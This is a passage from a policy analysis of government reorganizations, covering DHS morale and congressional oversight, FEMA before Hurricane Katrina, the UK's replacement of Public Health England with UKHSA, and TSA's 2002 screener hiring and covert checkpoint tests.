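DHS gained little from the broad personnel powers that had held up the Homeland Security Act in the Senate. In 2005 it issued rules that tied pay more closely to performance and limited what unions could negotiate. The unions sued, the courts blocked the limits on bargaining, and DHS eventually gave up the system. By then it had worked on the reform for years, never fully put it in place, and lost much of its staff's goodwill in the process.

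TSA's own founding law let its head set screeners' pay and working conditions outside the normal civil service rules. The agency at first refused to bargain with unions and allowed limited bargaining only in 2011. In 2023 its employees received a large pay rise, and TSA's score in the Partnership's index rose 12 points. The pay rise was probably the main reason, because satisfaction with pay improved sharply while leadership scores rose only slightly.

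Pay does not fully explain the low job satisfaction at DHS. In 2011 employees across the department were about as satisfied with their pay as other federal workers, but less satisfied with their jobs. GAO has also pressed TSA to find out why screeners are unhappy with their career prospects, and TSA's own analysis in September 2025 again identified a lack of opportunities for career development. Screeners' bargaining rights also remain in dispute. DHS announced in March 2025 that it would end them, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the decision in June.

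### The latest survey

The government canceled its annual employee survey in August 2025, so the Partnership for Public Service ran its own that November and December. DHS scored 26.1 out of 100, below the government-wide score of 32 but above the State Department's 20.1. These comparisons are safer than one with DHS's earlier score of 65.1, which came from a different survey. The Partnership's *2025 Public Service Viewpoint Survey Methodology* warns against comparing scores from the two surveys directly.

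Even that comparison needs care, because the respondents chose to take part and unhappy employees may have been more eager to do so. Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, objected that only 11,000 of about two million federal workers had answered, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*, though a random sample of that size would be more than large enough. At DHS, a little over 1,100 people answered, including only 56 from ICE, and the Partnership for Public Service said that its early findings for ICE and CBP represented only the people who had responded.

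Future comparisons will probably be even harder. In July 2026, Kupor told agencies that his office would no longer run the government-wide survey and that each agency must conduct its own (Kupor 2026, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*). If agencies change how they collect answers, evaluators may lose the only long record of morale at DHS.

### FEMA before Hurricane Katrina

The most serious charge against the merger is that it weakened FEMA before Hurricane Katrina, which struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. FEMA was slow to bring supplies and buses to New Orleans. Before 2003, FEMA's director reported to the president, and under President Clinton the director sat in the cabinet. Inside DHS, the director reported to the secretary, and the department gave some of FEMA's disaster preparedness work to other offices. The merger also put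 an agency that specialized in natural disasters into a department devoted mainly to counterterrorism.

Michael Brown, FEMA's director during the hurricane, later told senators that he had called the White House directly because going through DHS would have wasted time. His account supports the charge, but he had a strong interest in blaming the department because much of the public criticism targeted him.

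Others think FEMA's decline had different causes. When President Bush took office in 2001, two years before the merger, he did not keep FEMA's director in the cabinet. Brown had little experience with disasters before he joined FEMA. Local and state officials were also slow to evacuate residents who had no cars, and FEMA had no power to order an evacuation.

The Coast Guard joined DHS on the same day as FEMA and reported to the same secretary, yet it rescued tens of thousands of people after the storm, so being part of DHS did not stop every agency from acting quickly. However, the Coast Guard had its own helicopters and boats, and its local commanders could send them out without waiting for Washington. FEMA works mostly by paying and coordinating other organizations, so it depends much more on its standing within the government. A merger that put a new layer between FEMA and the president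 could therefore have damaged FEMA while leaving the Coast Guard almost unaffected.

So the merger plausibly contributed to the failure, though inexperienced leadership could have caused much of it even if FEMA had stayed independent. In 2006 Congress acted as if both explanations were partly right. It kept FEMA in DHS but returned its preparedness work, limited the secretary's power to remove its functions, and required future FEMA heads to have emergency management experience.

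FEMA's difficulties have continued. It missed its staffing targets from 2019 to 2022, and in 2025 GAO added federal disaster assistance to its High-Risk List. GAO partly blames the growing number of costly disasters, which no reorganization could have prevented. It also notes that more than 30 federal bodies share responsibility for disaster recovery. Most of them stayed outside DHS, so the 2003 merger did not bring that work together.

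### What the merger's defenders can claim

Supporters of the merger can fairly say that DHS has become a functioning department. It publishes reliable accounts, acts on more of GAO's recommendations than the average agency, and is no longer at the bottom of the morale rankings. They can also point to GAO's early finding that DHS made faster progress on its missions than on its management, which suggests that the agencies kept doing their work while headquarters struggled with payroll and accounts.

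Other evidence for the merger is weaker than it looks. GAO counts more than $2.4 billion in financial benefits since it put DHS on the High-Risk List, about nine times the known spending on personnel systems. But some of the largest savings came from reducing overpayments in grants and flood insurance, and other benefits came from raising the fees airlines pay towards security. The government could have made these changes with FEMA and TSA in separate departments.

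The merger was meant to make agencies coordinate better and share what they knew. GAO's ratings of the department's management do not measure whether they do. The department could have clean audits and higher morale while its 22 agencies still worked mostly apart. To find out whether the merger achieved its purpose, an evaluator would have to compare, for example, how often border inspectors' warnings reached airport security in time, before and after 2003.

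## Replacing a public health agency during a pandemic

The UK government reorganized its public health agency during an emergency, whereas Congress created DHS after the immediate emergency had passed. On 18 August 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Health Secretary Matt Hancock announced that he would abolish Public Health England (PHE), the agency responsible for protecting England from infectious disease.

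PHE's successor, UKHSA, is the third new body to take on this work since 2003. Until then, the Public Health Laboratory Service ran a network of laboratories across England and Wales, and an expert history for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) credits it with providing "important organisational continuity". The Health Protection Agency followed it in 2003, and PHE took over in 2013. PHE was itself a large merger, with more than 5,000 staff from 120 organizations, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). It also combined two previously separate kinds of work: health protection, such as controlling a measles outbreak, and health promotion, such as persuading people to stop smoking.

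### Where the functions went

The media reported leaked news of the abolition on Sunday 16 August 2020, so PHE's chief executive, Duncan Selbie, wrote to his staff that day. Two days later, he told them in *A message from Duncan Selbie* (Selbie, 2020) that he would stand aside.

Hancock immediately put PHE under one leadership team with NHS Test and Trace, which ran mass testing and contact tracing, and the Joint Biosecurity Centre, which analysed data on outbreaks. The government had set up both earlier in the pandemic. Dido Harding, the head of Test and Trace, became interim head of all three. The government called the combined body the National Institute for Health Protection and planned to open it formally in spring 2021, according to The BMJ's *Public Health England is axed in favour of new health protection agency*.

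The agency's name and leader both changed before it opened. Jenny Harries, England's deputy chief medical officer, replaced Harding. According to her witness statement (Harries, 2023), she was appointed chief executive of UKHSA on 1 April 2021. She took over Test and Trace on 7 May and had full responsibility for the new agency from 1 October, more than thirteen months after Hancock's announcement.

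UKHSA took over PHE's work on infectious disease and on chemical and radiation hazards, and added mass testing and contact tracing. According to an encyclopedia article on the UK Health Security Agency, PHE's health improvement work went to the health department. A new Office for Health Improvement and Disparities there took on preventing chronic disease, including work on smoking and obesity. After eight years, the government had thus separated the two main functions it combined in PHE in 2013.

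### The argument about timing

Hancock wanted one institution to concentrate on external threats, which he listed as "biological weapons, pandemics and infectious diseases of all kinds", according to City AM's *Matt Hancock officially scraps Public Health England*. PHE had the scientists and the regional outbreak teams, Test and Trace had the large testing operation, and the Joint Biosecurity Centre had the analysts. If a food factory reported fifty sick workers, officials might need help from all three to find out how far the infection had spread.

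This is a good argument for a single body, but a weaker one for creating it in August 2020. Hancock said that the three organizations already worked "incredibly closely" and that he wanted their integration to be "seamless" (AOL, *National Institute for Health Protection launched to 'fight health threats'*, 2020). He justified the timing by saying that ministers had to do everything they could to fulfil their responsibilities to the public (Ward, *Hancock unveils National Institute for Health Protection*, 2020). That explains why he wanted to act, but the joint leadership team, which started work the same day, could provide much of the benefit. The government could have kept that team and postponed the decision on PHE's future until the emergency was over.

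Moving quickly had one advantage, as it had for DHS, because large changes meet less opposition in a crisis. If ministers had waited until 2022, perhaps few of their colleagues would still have wanted to spend time or money preparing for pandemics.

Nigel Edwards, head of the health research charity the Nuffield Trust (2020), warned of a "major misstep" that would distract staff from their work on the next stage of the pandemic. He accepted that PHE was far from perfect but saw no clear argument that "rebranding and reshuffling" would solve the problems Hancock had described. The opposition Labour Party called the plan irresponsible and risky.

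Critics also accused ministers of shifting blame. The Centre for Health Services Studies' *Public Health England* recounts that newspapers and politicians had been attacking PHE since early July over the shortage of tests and the end of contact tracing in March. Social Care Today's *Hancock confirms public health changes* (2020) reported complaints that PHE had been "found guilty without a trial".

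PHE was an executive agency, so it belonged to the health department and ministers directed its work. Jonathan Ashworth, Labour's health spokesman, said that ministers had set out PHE's priorities the year before without mentioning preparation for a pandemic. If so, Hancock's department shared the blame. But the omission also supports Hancock's case for a specialized agency, because it suggests that an organization that also worked on smoking and obesity could neglect pandemics.

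### What the Inquiry found about early 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since examined many of the failures that critics attributed to PHE. Its first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had no system that it could scale up to test, trace and isolate people. The government had planned for influenza. The Independent's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that the Inquiry called leaving a coronavirus pandemic out of the official risk assessments a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the government's emergency planning unit. The health department's closing statement to the Inquiry (2025) noted that the government has since accepted that it should have been better prepared.

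Hancock put more of the blame on PHE. In May 2025 he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that PHE had advised him against large-scale testing or contact tracing. He had abolished the agency, so he had an obvious interest in saying this. He also said that most Western countries and the World Health Organization shared the thinking behind the advice, which makes it less likely that a differently organized English agency would have advised otherwise.

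Scientists had developed an effective test by mid-January 2020, but the UK's system for testing, tracing and isolating people could handle relatively few cases. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report on testing (2026) attributes the end of community testing in March 2020 to a lack of tests, equipment and processing capacity. Ministers then expanded the system, but poor planning slowed them down, as did their failure to work with outside laboratories and with local authorities that knew how to trace contacts. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government 'effectively blind' during pandemic, inquiry finds* quotes these findings. Different advice from Public Health England in January might have persuaded ministers to buy equipment earlier, but it could not have produced a large testing system within weeks.

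The Inquiry has also criticized the people PHE answered to. Its second report, in November 2025, found that Hancock gave the prime minister's office a false impression of how well his department could cope, and that the department's top official, Chris Wormald, failed to correct it (Markson 2025, *Covid Inquiry*).

These findings mostly support the critics of the abolition. PHE probably deserves some blame for its advice, but the largest failures the Inquiry identified were in planning across government and in the health department. The UK Health Security Agency, like PHE, is an executive agency of that department, so the reorganization did not make the country's experts more independent of ministers.

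### The accounts

In January 2023 Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, declined to give an opinion on UKHSA's first accounts because he had too little evidence to judge the figures. Auditors call this a disclaimer, and it does not mean that they found errors or theft. Disclaimers are very rare for UK public bodies, and the previous one was in 2006, according to Civil Service World's *UKHSA condemned by MPs for staggering financial failings*.

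The accounts covered the agency's first six months of operation, to March 2022. Minutes of UKHSA's audit committee list the auditors' concerns as stock, bank reconciliations, controls and governance. The auditors considered taking more time but concluded that doing so was unlikely to change their opinion.

The largest item was the stock worth £3.3 billion that UKHSA inherited from Test and Trace. UKHSA could not properly show from its records how it had used this stock. It also did not perform bank reconciliations, in which staff compare an organization's own record of payments with its bank statements. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for Parliament, called this check "one of the most basic financial controls for an organisation", The Independent reported in July 2023.

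The agency's leaders lacked the usual structure for catching such problems. UKHSA had no formal board or audit committee during 2021–22, according to ICAEW's *NAO criticises governance at new health body* (2023). It also operated without a budget from the health department, according to Social Care Today's *UK Health Security Agency established with weak financial controls report shows* (2023). The committee also criticized the department for appointing Harries, a doctor who had no previous technical experience in some parts of running a complex organization. Harries replied that UKHSA had "inherited significant pre-existing accounts challenges without full governance autonomy", according to Eastern Eye.

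Davies disclaimed the accounts for 2022–23 as well, partly because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances, which nobody could verify. The National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care accounts 2022-23* adds that UKHSA could now supply lists of its transactions and evidence for the auditors' samples, although this took extensive work. The other reason was that the auditors could not check the Covid Vaccine Unit's closing balances in time. Dunton's *UKHSA and DHSC accused of 'getting financial-management basics unacceptably wrong'* reports that UKHSA attributed this to a new variant, which had forced it to change its forecasts of vaccine demand.

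For 2023–24, the auditors found "significant improvements" and gave an opinion, though a qualified one, according to the National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care annual report and accounts 2023-24*. A qualified opinion means that they accepted the accounts apart from specified problems. They still lacked evidence for some of the year's transactions and for the earlier figures. UKHSA therefore took about two and a half years from opening to produce accounts that an auditor could assess.

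### Damage from the pandemic and damage from the timing

The worst testing failures came in the first half of 2020, before Hancock's announcement, so the reorganization cannot have caused them. It should not be credited with the recovery either. The Inquiry judged the expanded testing system "extremely effective" once established, but the government had created Test and Trace before it decided to abolish PHE, and UKHSA inherited the system.

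Between August 2020 and October 2021, the most plausible harm the timing could have caused was to distract staff, but the evidence for this is thin. Edwards gave his warning on the day of the announcement, so it was a prediction. PHE's staff learned from the press that their agency would close, which probably made it harder to concentrate, but they continued to work under the old structure through the following winter. An evaluator could compare how quickly PHE's regional teams investigated outbreaks before and after the announcement, but any slowdown might have come from the extra work created by the steep rise in infections that autumn.

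The accounts are better evidence of damage, although the pandemic explains some of it. The health department was not merged or abolished, but it also lost control of its stock. It overpaid for and over-ordered £14.9 billion of supplies, according to the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2024). Test and Trace had made large purchases in an emergency, and auditors would probably have found problems in its records whichever organisation took it over.

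The opening date made matters worse because UKHSA took over stock and contracts halfway through the UK government's financial year, which starts on 1 April. If it had opened on 1 April 2022, it could have started with a full set of closing balances from the old bodies, and the three organizations could have kept working under joint leadership until then.

The health department had more than thirteen months between the announcement and the opening to arrange the missing board, audit committee and budget. Other new agencies have had far less time. Haste is therefore a poor excuse for these failures of preparation, which the department could have avoided without delaying the merger.

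### Readiness for the next pandemic

Hancock promised that the new body would maintain vigilance "for years to come". Under the government's pandemic strategy of March 2026, which came with about £1 billion for health protection, UKHSA will build new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing (UK Government, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*). This suggests that more than four years after opening, UKHSA did not have a full replacement for Test and Trace ready for use. A standby testing system is expensive between pandemics, so ministers' spending choices may explain the gap more than the merger does.

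The strategy draws on Exercise Pegasus, in which every government department responded to a simulated disease over several weeks in autumn 2025. Before COVID-19 the government had never rehearsed mass testing or mass contact tracing, so exercises like this are an improvement, but the government could have held them without replacing PHE.

UKHSA's ordinary work is harder to assess. In August 2026 the agency reported that newborn intensive care admissions had fallen by 50 percent in the first full year of a programme to vaccinate mothers against RSV, a virus that infects the lungs. The fall is good news about the vaccine but weak evidence about the reorganization, because PHE could presumably have supported the same programme.

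Hancock also said that the new institute would work "very much locally" with the public health directors employed by local councils. In November 2026 those directors were still asking for better access to data. *ADPH responds to Covid-19 Public Inquiry Report on Module 7* (De Souza, 2026) sets out their association's request that the health service and councils routinely share information down to postcode level. The association naturally wants more resources for its members, but the Inquiry's findings on early contact tracing support its case. Hancock's merger joined three national bodies, but a council tracing an outbreak in one street also needs data from its local hospitals and clinics.

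## Oversight of Homeland Security by many congressional committees

Unlike the UK Health Security Agency, which answers to ministers in a single department, DHS answers to the president and to dozens of congressional committees and subcommittees. Many of these already supervised its agencies before the merger.

### How committees divide the work

Authorizing committees write the laws that define what an agency may do, and appropriations committees decide how much it may spend each year. The House and Senate each have both kinds, so at least four committees oversee every agency. Committees also hold hearings and request documents, and Senate committees examine the president's nominees.

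House Rule X lists the subjects that belong to each committee, and the Speaker sends each new bill to the committees whose subjects it touches. The House adopts its own rules, separately from laws about the executive branch, so its transportation committee kept authority over the Coast Guard when the Homeland Security Act moved the service out of the Transportation Department. The act asked both chambers to review their committee structure, but the Congressional Research Service notes that this did not oblige them to act.

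Customs and Border Protection was formed from parts of the Agriculture, Justice and Treasury Departments. In 2021 seven House committees still had authority over some of its work, according to Good Authority's *There's just one Department of Homeland Security* (2021).

Some committees protected their authority while Congress was still writing the law. The House Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes and trade, added a provision that kept customs revenue with the Treasury, and therefore within the committee's own jurisdiction. After the act passed, four Senate committees claimed the right to examine the nominations of the department's first leaders. O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues (2015) tell this history in detail in *Turf Wars*. All were current or former staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, which would gain power if Congress consolidated oversight, so their recommendations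 need more caution than their account of events.

### Counting the committees

The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, found that DHS officials reported to 88 committees and subcommittees in 2004, according to OODA Loop (2005). The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the number at 86 for 2003 and 108 for 2012. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Export Control Challenges Associated with Securing the Homeland* (2012) also lists 108.

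The DHS office that deals with Congress counted 119 bodies overseeing the department for 2011–12. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2014) divides these into 92 committees and subcommittees and 27 caucuses, commissions and other groups, but O'Hara and colleagues describe all 119 as committees and subcommittees. The figure of 108 had appeared in a radio report by 2010, so people who used it later may have been repeating an old number. More recently, the Atlantic Council (2020) and Good Authority both put the total above 90.

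Oversight of DHS is fragmented, but much less than a figure of 119 suggests. All these counts give a committee that contacted DHS once the same weight as one that contacted it every week. DHS recorded 1,650 hearings, briefings and meetings with House committees in 2011–12. The Homeland Security Committee accounted for 47 percent, the Appropriations Committee for 22 percent, and the Budget Committee for 0.1 percent, or one or two contacts in two years. In the Senate, the equivalents of the Homeland Security and Appropriations committees accounted for 74 percent of 1,346 contacts.

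The Defense Department, with about ten times the budget of DHS, reports to 36 committees and subcommittees. Even by the lower count of 92, DHS reports to about two and a half times as many.

DHS also spends more time on Congress than similar departments do. Michael Chertoff, who led DHS from 2005 to 2009, said it gave more than 5,000 briefings and took part in 370 hearings in 2007–08. The Department of Veterans Affairs, with a similar budget, testified at half as many hearings and gave less than a tenth as many briefings. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained to the House Rules Committee (2014) that committees almost never coordinated their requests.

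Critics often cite DHS's estimate that it spent 66 working years and $10 million answering Congress in 2009. Those working years equal the labor of fewer than one in 3,000 of the department's more than 200,000 employees. The demand on the time of a few senior officials is probably a larger burden. James Schlesinger, the first energy secretary, told the House that he had spent half his time in that job on Capitol Hill.

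### The 9/11 Commission's recommendation

In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that each chamber oversee DHS through no more than one authorizing committee and one appropriations subcommittee. Congress could then ask the secretary whether the department had the resources to prevent major attacks, and hold the secretary accountable for the results.

The House had already consolidated its appropriations oversight in January 2003, when its Appropriations Committee created a subcommittee to match the new department. Consolidating authorizing oversight was harder, because other committees would have to give up jurisdiction. A temporary select committee held hearings on the question in 2003 and 2004. Academics and former officials all supported a committee for homeland security, while several leaders of existing committees objected.

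In January 2005 the House made the Homeland Security Committee permanent but left large gaps in its authority. The committee gained authority over border security and customs, but not over immigration policy or customs revenue. It also gained authority over port security, but could not legislate alone on any port measure that involved the Coast Guard. Its broadest subject was "overall homeland security policy", but the chairman of the Rules Committee promised members that the House would not use this phrase to take particular bills away from other committees. By 2015 the committee had received only one bill under that heading.

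The Senate gave the main oversight role to its existing Governmental Affairs Committee and renamed it the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The committee's list of subjects for the 2025–26 Congress still includes the census and the national archives.

Members had good reasons to resist a larger change. A seat on a committee that oversees DHS can help a member obtain security grants, disaster relief or visas for constituents, and lets the member question officials on television about immigration or terrorism. Giving up the seat ends these advantages immediately, while any improvement in national security is shared by the whole country. Some members also believed that a new committee would know less. James Oberstar, the senior Democrat on the transportation committee, predicted that a new committee would take years to match the quality of the existing committees' work.

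### How many overseers can weaken control

Chertoff thought that inconsistent directions from the committees were a bigger problem than the time the committees took up. If one committee tells the Coast Guard to patrol ports more often and another wants more fishing inspections, the Coast Guard cannot fully satisfy both without more boats. Its leaders can then follow the instruction they prefer and point to the committee that gave it when the other complains.

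Such conflicts are not always harmful. Norman Ornstein, a scholar of Congress, told the House that the older committees would press agencies to continue their old functions, though he accepted that these functions were appropriate. He wanted a new committee as a counterweight. But if the merger took resources away from older missions such as marine safety, it would be useful to have a committee that keeps asking about them.

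Having many overseers can also leave no one responsible. In 2020 the department's intelligence office circulated reports on journalists to law enforcement officers deployed in Portland, Oregon. Good Authority says that Congress provided little oversight and cites this as an example of committees not knowing which of them should act. Each committee also has less reason to use its limited staff time on an investigation when another committee might do it.

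Shared authority also makes it harder to pass laws, because each committee that receives a bill can delay it by doing nothing. In the Congress of 2011–12, a bill on biological and other unconventional weapons went to the Homeland Security Committee and five others. Only the Homeland Security Committee held a session to amend it, and the bill died when that Congress ended. Most bills die in committee, so this case alone is weak evidence that shared authority blocks legislation.

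The department's lack of a regular authorizing law is better evidence. Such a law lets Congress revise an agency's mandate as circumstances change. O'Hara and colleagues report that Congress had not reauthorized DHS as a whole since 2002, despite attempts for the fiscal years 2007, 2008 and 2012. The House stripped important provisions from one of these bills to satisfy other committee chairmen. In 2015 the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, still had no statute setting out its responsibilities. McCaul made reauthorization a priority that year, according to Sunnylands, a foundation that had cosponsored a task force on the subject. *Full Committee Markup* lists separate, narrower bills that his old committee, the House Committee on Homeland Security, was considering in June 2026, on subjects such as northern border security and training for intelligence staff.

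Congress does pass a defense authorization law every year, even though other committees also claim jurisdiction over parts of the bill. Their chairmen protect those claims by exchanging letters with the armed services committees and sending members to the final negotiations. Having a clear lead committee therefore seems to matter more than having few committees.

### What federal executives report

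Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested whether Congress has more influence over an agency when more committees oversee it. In 2007 and 2008 they surveyed federal executives and program managers, and 2,225 people from 128 agencies and bureaus replied, a response rate of 33 percent. They asked how much influence the White House and congressional committees had over the agency's policy decisions, and how many committees actively oversaw it. They then subtracted each respondent's rating of the committees' influence from the rating for the White House, which gave a score from −4 (complete dominance by Congress) to +4 (complete dominance by the White House).

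People in agencies overseen by more committees rated the president's influence higher relative to that of Congress. Each step up the scale for the number of committees, such as from "1–2" to "3–4", was associated with a 0.22-point rise in the president's relative influence. The difference between no committees and nine or more was about one point, equivalent to Congress's influence falling from "a good bit" to "some" while the president's stays the same. Within a single agency, people who dealt with more committees also rated the president's relative influence higher, but the effect was only about a third as large.

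Agencies with many different tasks might both attract more committees and be harder for Congress to control, but the result held after adjusting for the number of policy areas. It also held after adjusting for the agency's political leaning and its importance to President Bush's agenda. The study found no sign that committees had multiplied in response to growing White House involvement.

DHS was among the agencies with the most active oversight. Its executives reported an average of seven or eight active committees, far fewer than the 108 usually quoted, though different executives may have counted different committees. The Veterans Benefits Administration scored about two steps lower. By the study's estimate, that gap would give the president roughly 0.45 points more relative influence at DHS, a noticeable but moderate shift.

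The study is the best evidence that many committees can weaken Congress, but it covers only one Congress, in which Democrats faced a Republican president, and it relies on officials' perceptions of influence. More importantly, it compares the influence of Congress with that of the president, not how well agencies perform. O'Hara and colleagues claim that a department overseen by so many committees is "effectively accountable to no one", but the survey suggests that it becomes more accountable to the White House.

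### The case for overlapping committees

Henry Waxman, a senior House Democrat, argued in 2004 that a single committee tends to become "quite comfortable with the bureaucracy". Its members depend on the department for information and favors, and may have supported the programs they are supposed to examine. A committee with a different interest has less reason to protect officials. James Sensenbrenner, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, similarly feared that a committee focused on security would sacrifice civil liberties.

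The leaders of the Agriculture Committee told the House that they had worked with DHS to reverse a plan to replace specialist agricultural inspectors with ordinary border officers, who lacked the expertise to recognize threats to crops and livestock. A committee concerned mainly with terrorism might have missed the problem.

These witnesses were defending their own authority, just as the Homeland Security Committee's staff were seeking more. But the objection to single-committee oversight is sound, and it is compatible with the strongest argument for consolidation, because several committees can investigate a department without all of them having the power to block its main law. A 2013 task force proposed something close to this. Sunnylands' *New report calls attention to unfulfilled recommendation by 9/11 Commission* summarizes its proposals for a structure like the Defense Department's,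 overlapping committee membership, and an authorization bill.

### Oversight in 2026 and the next Congress

Congress has made only small changes since 2005. House committees signed agreements in 2017 and 2021 to coordinate their work on DHS. The Homeland Security Committee's subjects now include cybersecurity, according to the House of Representatives' *House Committee on Homeland Security*, but they still exclude immigration policy and immigration enforcement away from the border, which includes much of ICE's controversial work.

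After the November 2026 elections, Democrats prepared to take over the committees in January 2027. They planned to investigate ICE's rapid expansion and the staffing cuts at the department's cybersecurity agency, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to face aggressive investigations, oversight in next Congress* (2026). Bennie Thompson is likely to lead the House Homeland Security Committee and Maggie Hassan its Senate counterpart. Bazail-Eimil and Miller, in *Bennie Thompson has big plans to clean up DHS in 2027*, report that the judiciary committees of both chambers and the House Oversight Committee also plan to examine immigration enforcement. The plans Thompson described to them include investigations and new rules for ICE, but no transfer of authority between committees.

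Thompson also complained that DHS had not briefed his committee on recent cyber outages, whereas McCaul had complained twelve years earlier of too many briefings. The number of committees had hardly changed, but in 2026 the president's party controlled both chambers and had less reason to press the department for answers.

Representative Delia Ramirez would go further and break DHS into independent agencies. She plans to introduce a bill by 2027, according to *A plan to dismantle DHS is moving from idea to legislation* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The separate agencies would fit the older committees' jurisdictions better, but creating them would require another reorganization.

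Congress has weakened one of its few concentrated forms of control over the department. After DHS went 75 days without regular funding in 2026, Republicans funded ICE and the Border Patrol for three years through a special budget law, outside the annual appropriations process. Mark Amodei, the Republican who leads the House subcommittee that normally sets the department's budget, objected to this method in *Amodei Remarks at Oversight Hearing on Department of Homeland Security (As Prepared)*, even though he wanted both agencies to have reliable funding. While that money lasts, his subcommittee will find it harder to make either agency change its conduct by threatening to withhold funds.

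## Airport screening: hiring fast, covert tests and value for money

TSA's founding law set hiring deadlines that were easy to check. The agency had to replace private contractors' employees with federal staff, recruiting passenger screeners for every commercial airport by 19 November 2002 and baggage screeners by 31 December. TSA met the deadlines, but the recruiting cost far more than planned, and undercover testers later got most of their forbidden items past its checkpoints.

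### Hiring 56,000 people

TSA started with 12 employees and relied on executives on loan from companies and other agencies. *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), an audit by the DHS inspector general, reports that in January 2002 TSA invited bids for a recruiting contract without knowing how many screeners it needed. It told bidders to assume 28,000 to 50,000 or more. NCS Pearson, a testing and recruitment company, won the contract in February. It planned to hire 30,000 screeners through its existing offices for up to $104 million, and expected to need only 35,000 applicants.

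With so much unknown, TSA could not negotiate a fixed price, so it paid for hours worked, which left the government with most of the risk of an overrun. Within a month TSA decided that candidates should not have to drive more than two hours, so it told Pearson to open about 150 temporary assessment centers. The auditors found no sign that TSA had first worked out the cost. Pearson did not receive a schedule of airports until 14 June, and estimates of the staff needed kept changing, between 60,000 and 90,000.

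By the end of the year TSA had hired 56,267 screeners for about 433 airports, and the contract's ceiling had risen to $741 million, about seven times the original figure. Much of the criticism concerned interviews at hotels and resorts, including a spa hotel in Telluride, Colorado. The Vindicator's *Contract to hire screeners adds $343 million, but why?* attributes almost half of the final cost to changing the interview sites. Officials said Pearson had attracted too few candidates to its own centers, but internal documents conflicted with this.

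The number of applicants probably mattered at least as much as the hotels. Pearson assessed more than nine times as many people as it had planned for. If the plan was 35,000, that means at least 315,000 people at no more than about $2,350 each, compared with almost $3,000 each under the original contract. This comparison makes Pearson look somewhat better than it should, because applicants who failed the early computer tests never reached the more expensive medical ones. Still, it suggests that TSA's biggest mistake was to sign a contract before anyone knew how many people it would need or how many applicants would fail.

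Supervision was also poor. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found weak controls and urged TSA in July 2002 to bring in the Defense Contract Audit Agency. Its auditors later found $298 million of expenses without adequate supporting documents and declined to give an opinion on the costs. TSA settled for $741 million, $144 million less than Pearson had billed. In 2008 the company agreed to pay back $5.6 million to resolve allegations that it had charged incorrect rates for subcontractors' labor, according to Washington Technology's *NCS Pearson to refund government for TSA overcharges* (2008).

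Haste is a good explanation for the size of the 2002 overrun, but a weaker one for the lax supervision. In 2016, with no comparable emergency, TSA awarded another recruiting contract, worth up to $290 million, to the consulting firm Accenture. The DHS inspector general's audit of that contract, *TSA Needs to Improve Its Oversight for Human Capital Contracts* (2021), concluded that TSA had again failed to manage the money responsibly, as HSToday reported.

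### What the deadline measured

The deadline was for putting federal employees at the checkpoints, so TSA could have met it with screeners who were no better at finding weapons than the people they replaced.

It also could not show whether the new screeners were ready. In April 2026 the agency's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, told Congress that a new officer takes four to six months to train, according to The Spokesman-Review's *TSA looks to privatize amid continued funding lapse woes*. The job may have been simpler in 2002, but Pearson could not begin most of its recruiting until almost halfway through the contract, so many screeners must have been very new at the deadline.

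TSA made its job offers subject to background checks, but the number of people hired does not show how thorough those checks were. A more recent vetting problem involved airport workers rather than screeners. Newhouse (2026), in *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*, reports that TSA failed to enforce its own rules at about 20 airports. Some workers kept active badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them. The rush to hire screeners in 2002 can hardly explain a lapse more than twenty years later.

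One argument for the deadline is that TSA moves much more slowly without one. In 2002 the government set a date and then paid whatever it took to meet it. At current funding, TSA will not have its newer bag scanners at every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049, according to *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) from A4A, the main US airline association. The airlines want the government to pay for the scanners, but the 2049 date is TSA's own estimate, and the agency attributes the delay to funding rather than technology.

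### How covert tests work

Covert tests come much closer to measuring what passengers care about. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) describes how TSA runs them. Testers notify the airport's federal security director and the local police just before testing starts. Afterwards they review the result with the screeners, and anyone who failed must complete extra training before doing that task again. The inspector general's auditors run separate tests.

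Covert tests estimate how likely screening is to stop an item that someone has brought to the airport. They don't measure how often police would have caught the person earlier, whether a bomb would have worked, or what other passengers would have done.

Results from different years are also hard to compare because testers decide how difficult to make each attempt, so a change in the detection rate could reflect a change in the test. To tell whether federal screeners were better than the contractors' staff before 9/11, an evaluator would need tests from both periods that used similar items and equally skilled testers.

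### The results of 2015 and 2017

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) revealed in June 2015 that screeners had missed the prohibited item in 67 of 70 covert tests. Seventy tests are few, but enough to rule out bad luck. If they were a fair sample of such attempts, the true failure rate was probably between 88 and 99 percent.

TSA's standard reply to results like this was the one its head, John Pistole, gave Congress in 2013: the agency's testers were "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures and could exploit weaknesses that no real attacker would find. This defense does not fit the 2015 tests well. Auditors from the inspector general's office carried them out, and Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* reports that Inspector General John Roth told Congress they had no "specialized background or training". The result did not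 surprise TSA, because its own covert tests had shown much the same, Roth said in Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

Roth blamed human error, often a simple failure to follow the rules. He said that for some systems the government had spent billions on technology without any improvement in test results. His office found no noticeable progress in checked baggage screening after TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training since 2009. TSA responded to the 2015 leak by opening a training academy and changing its procedures.

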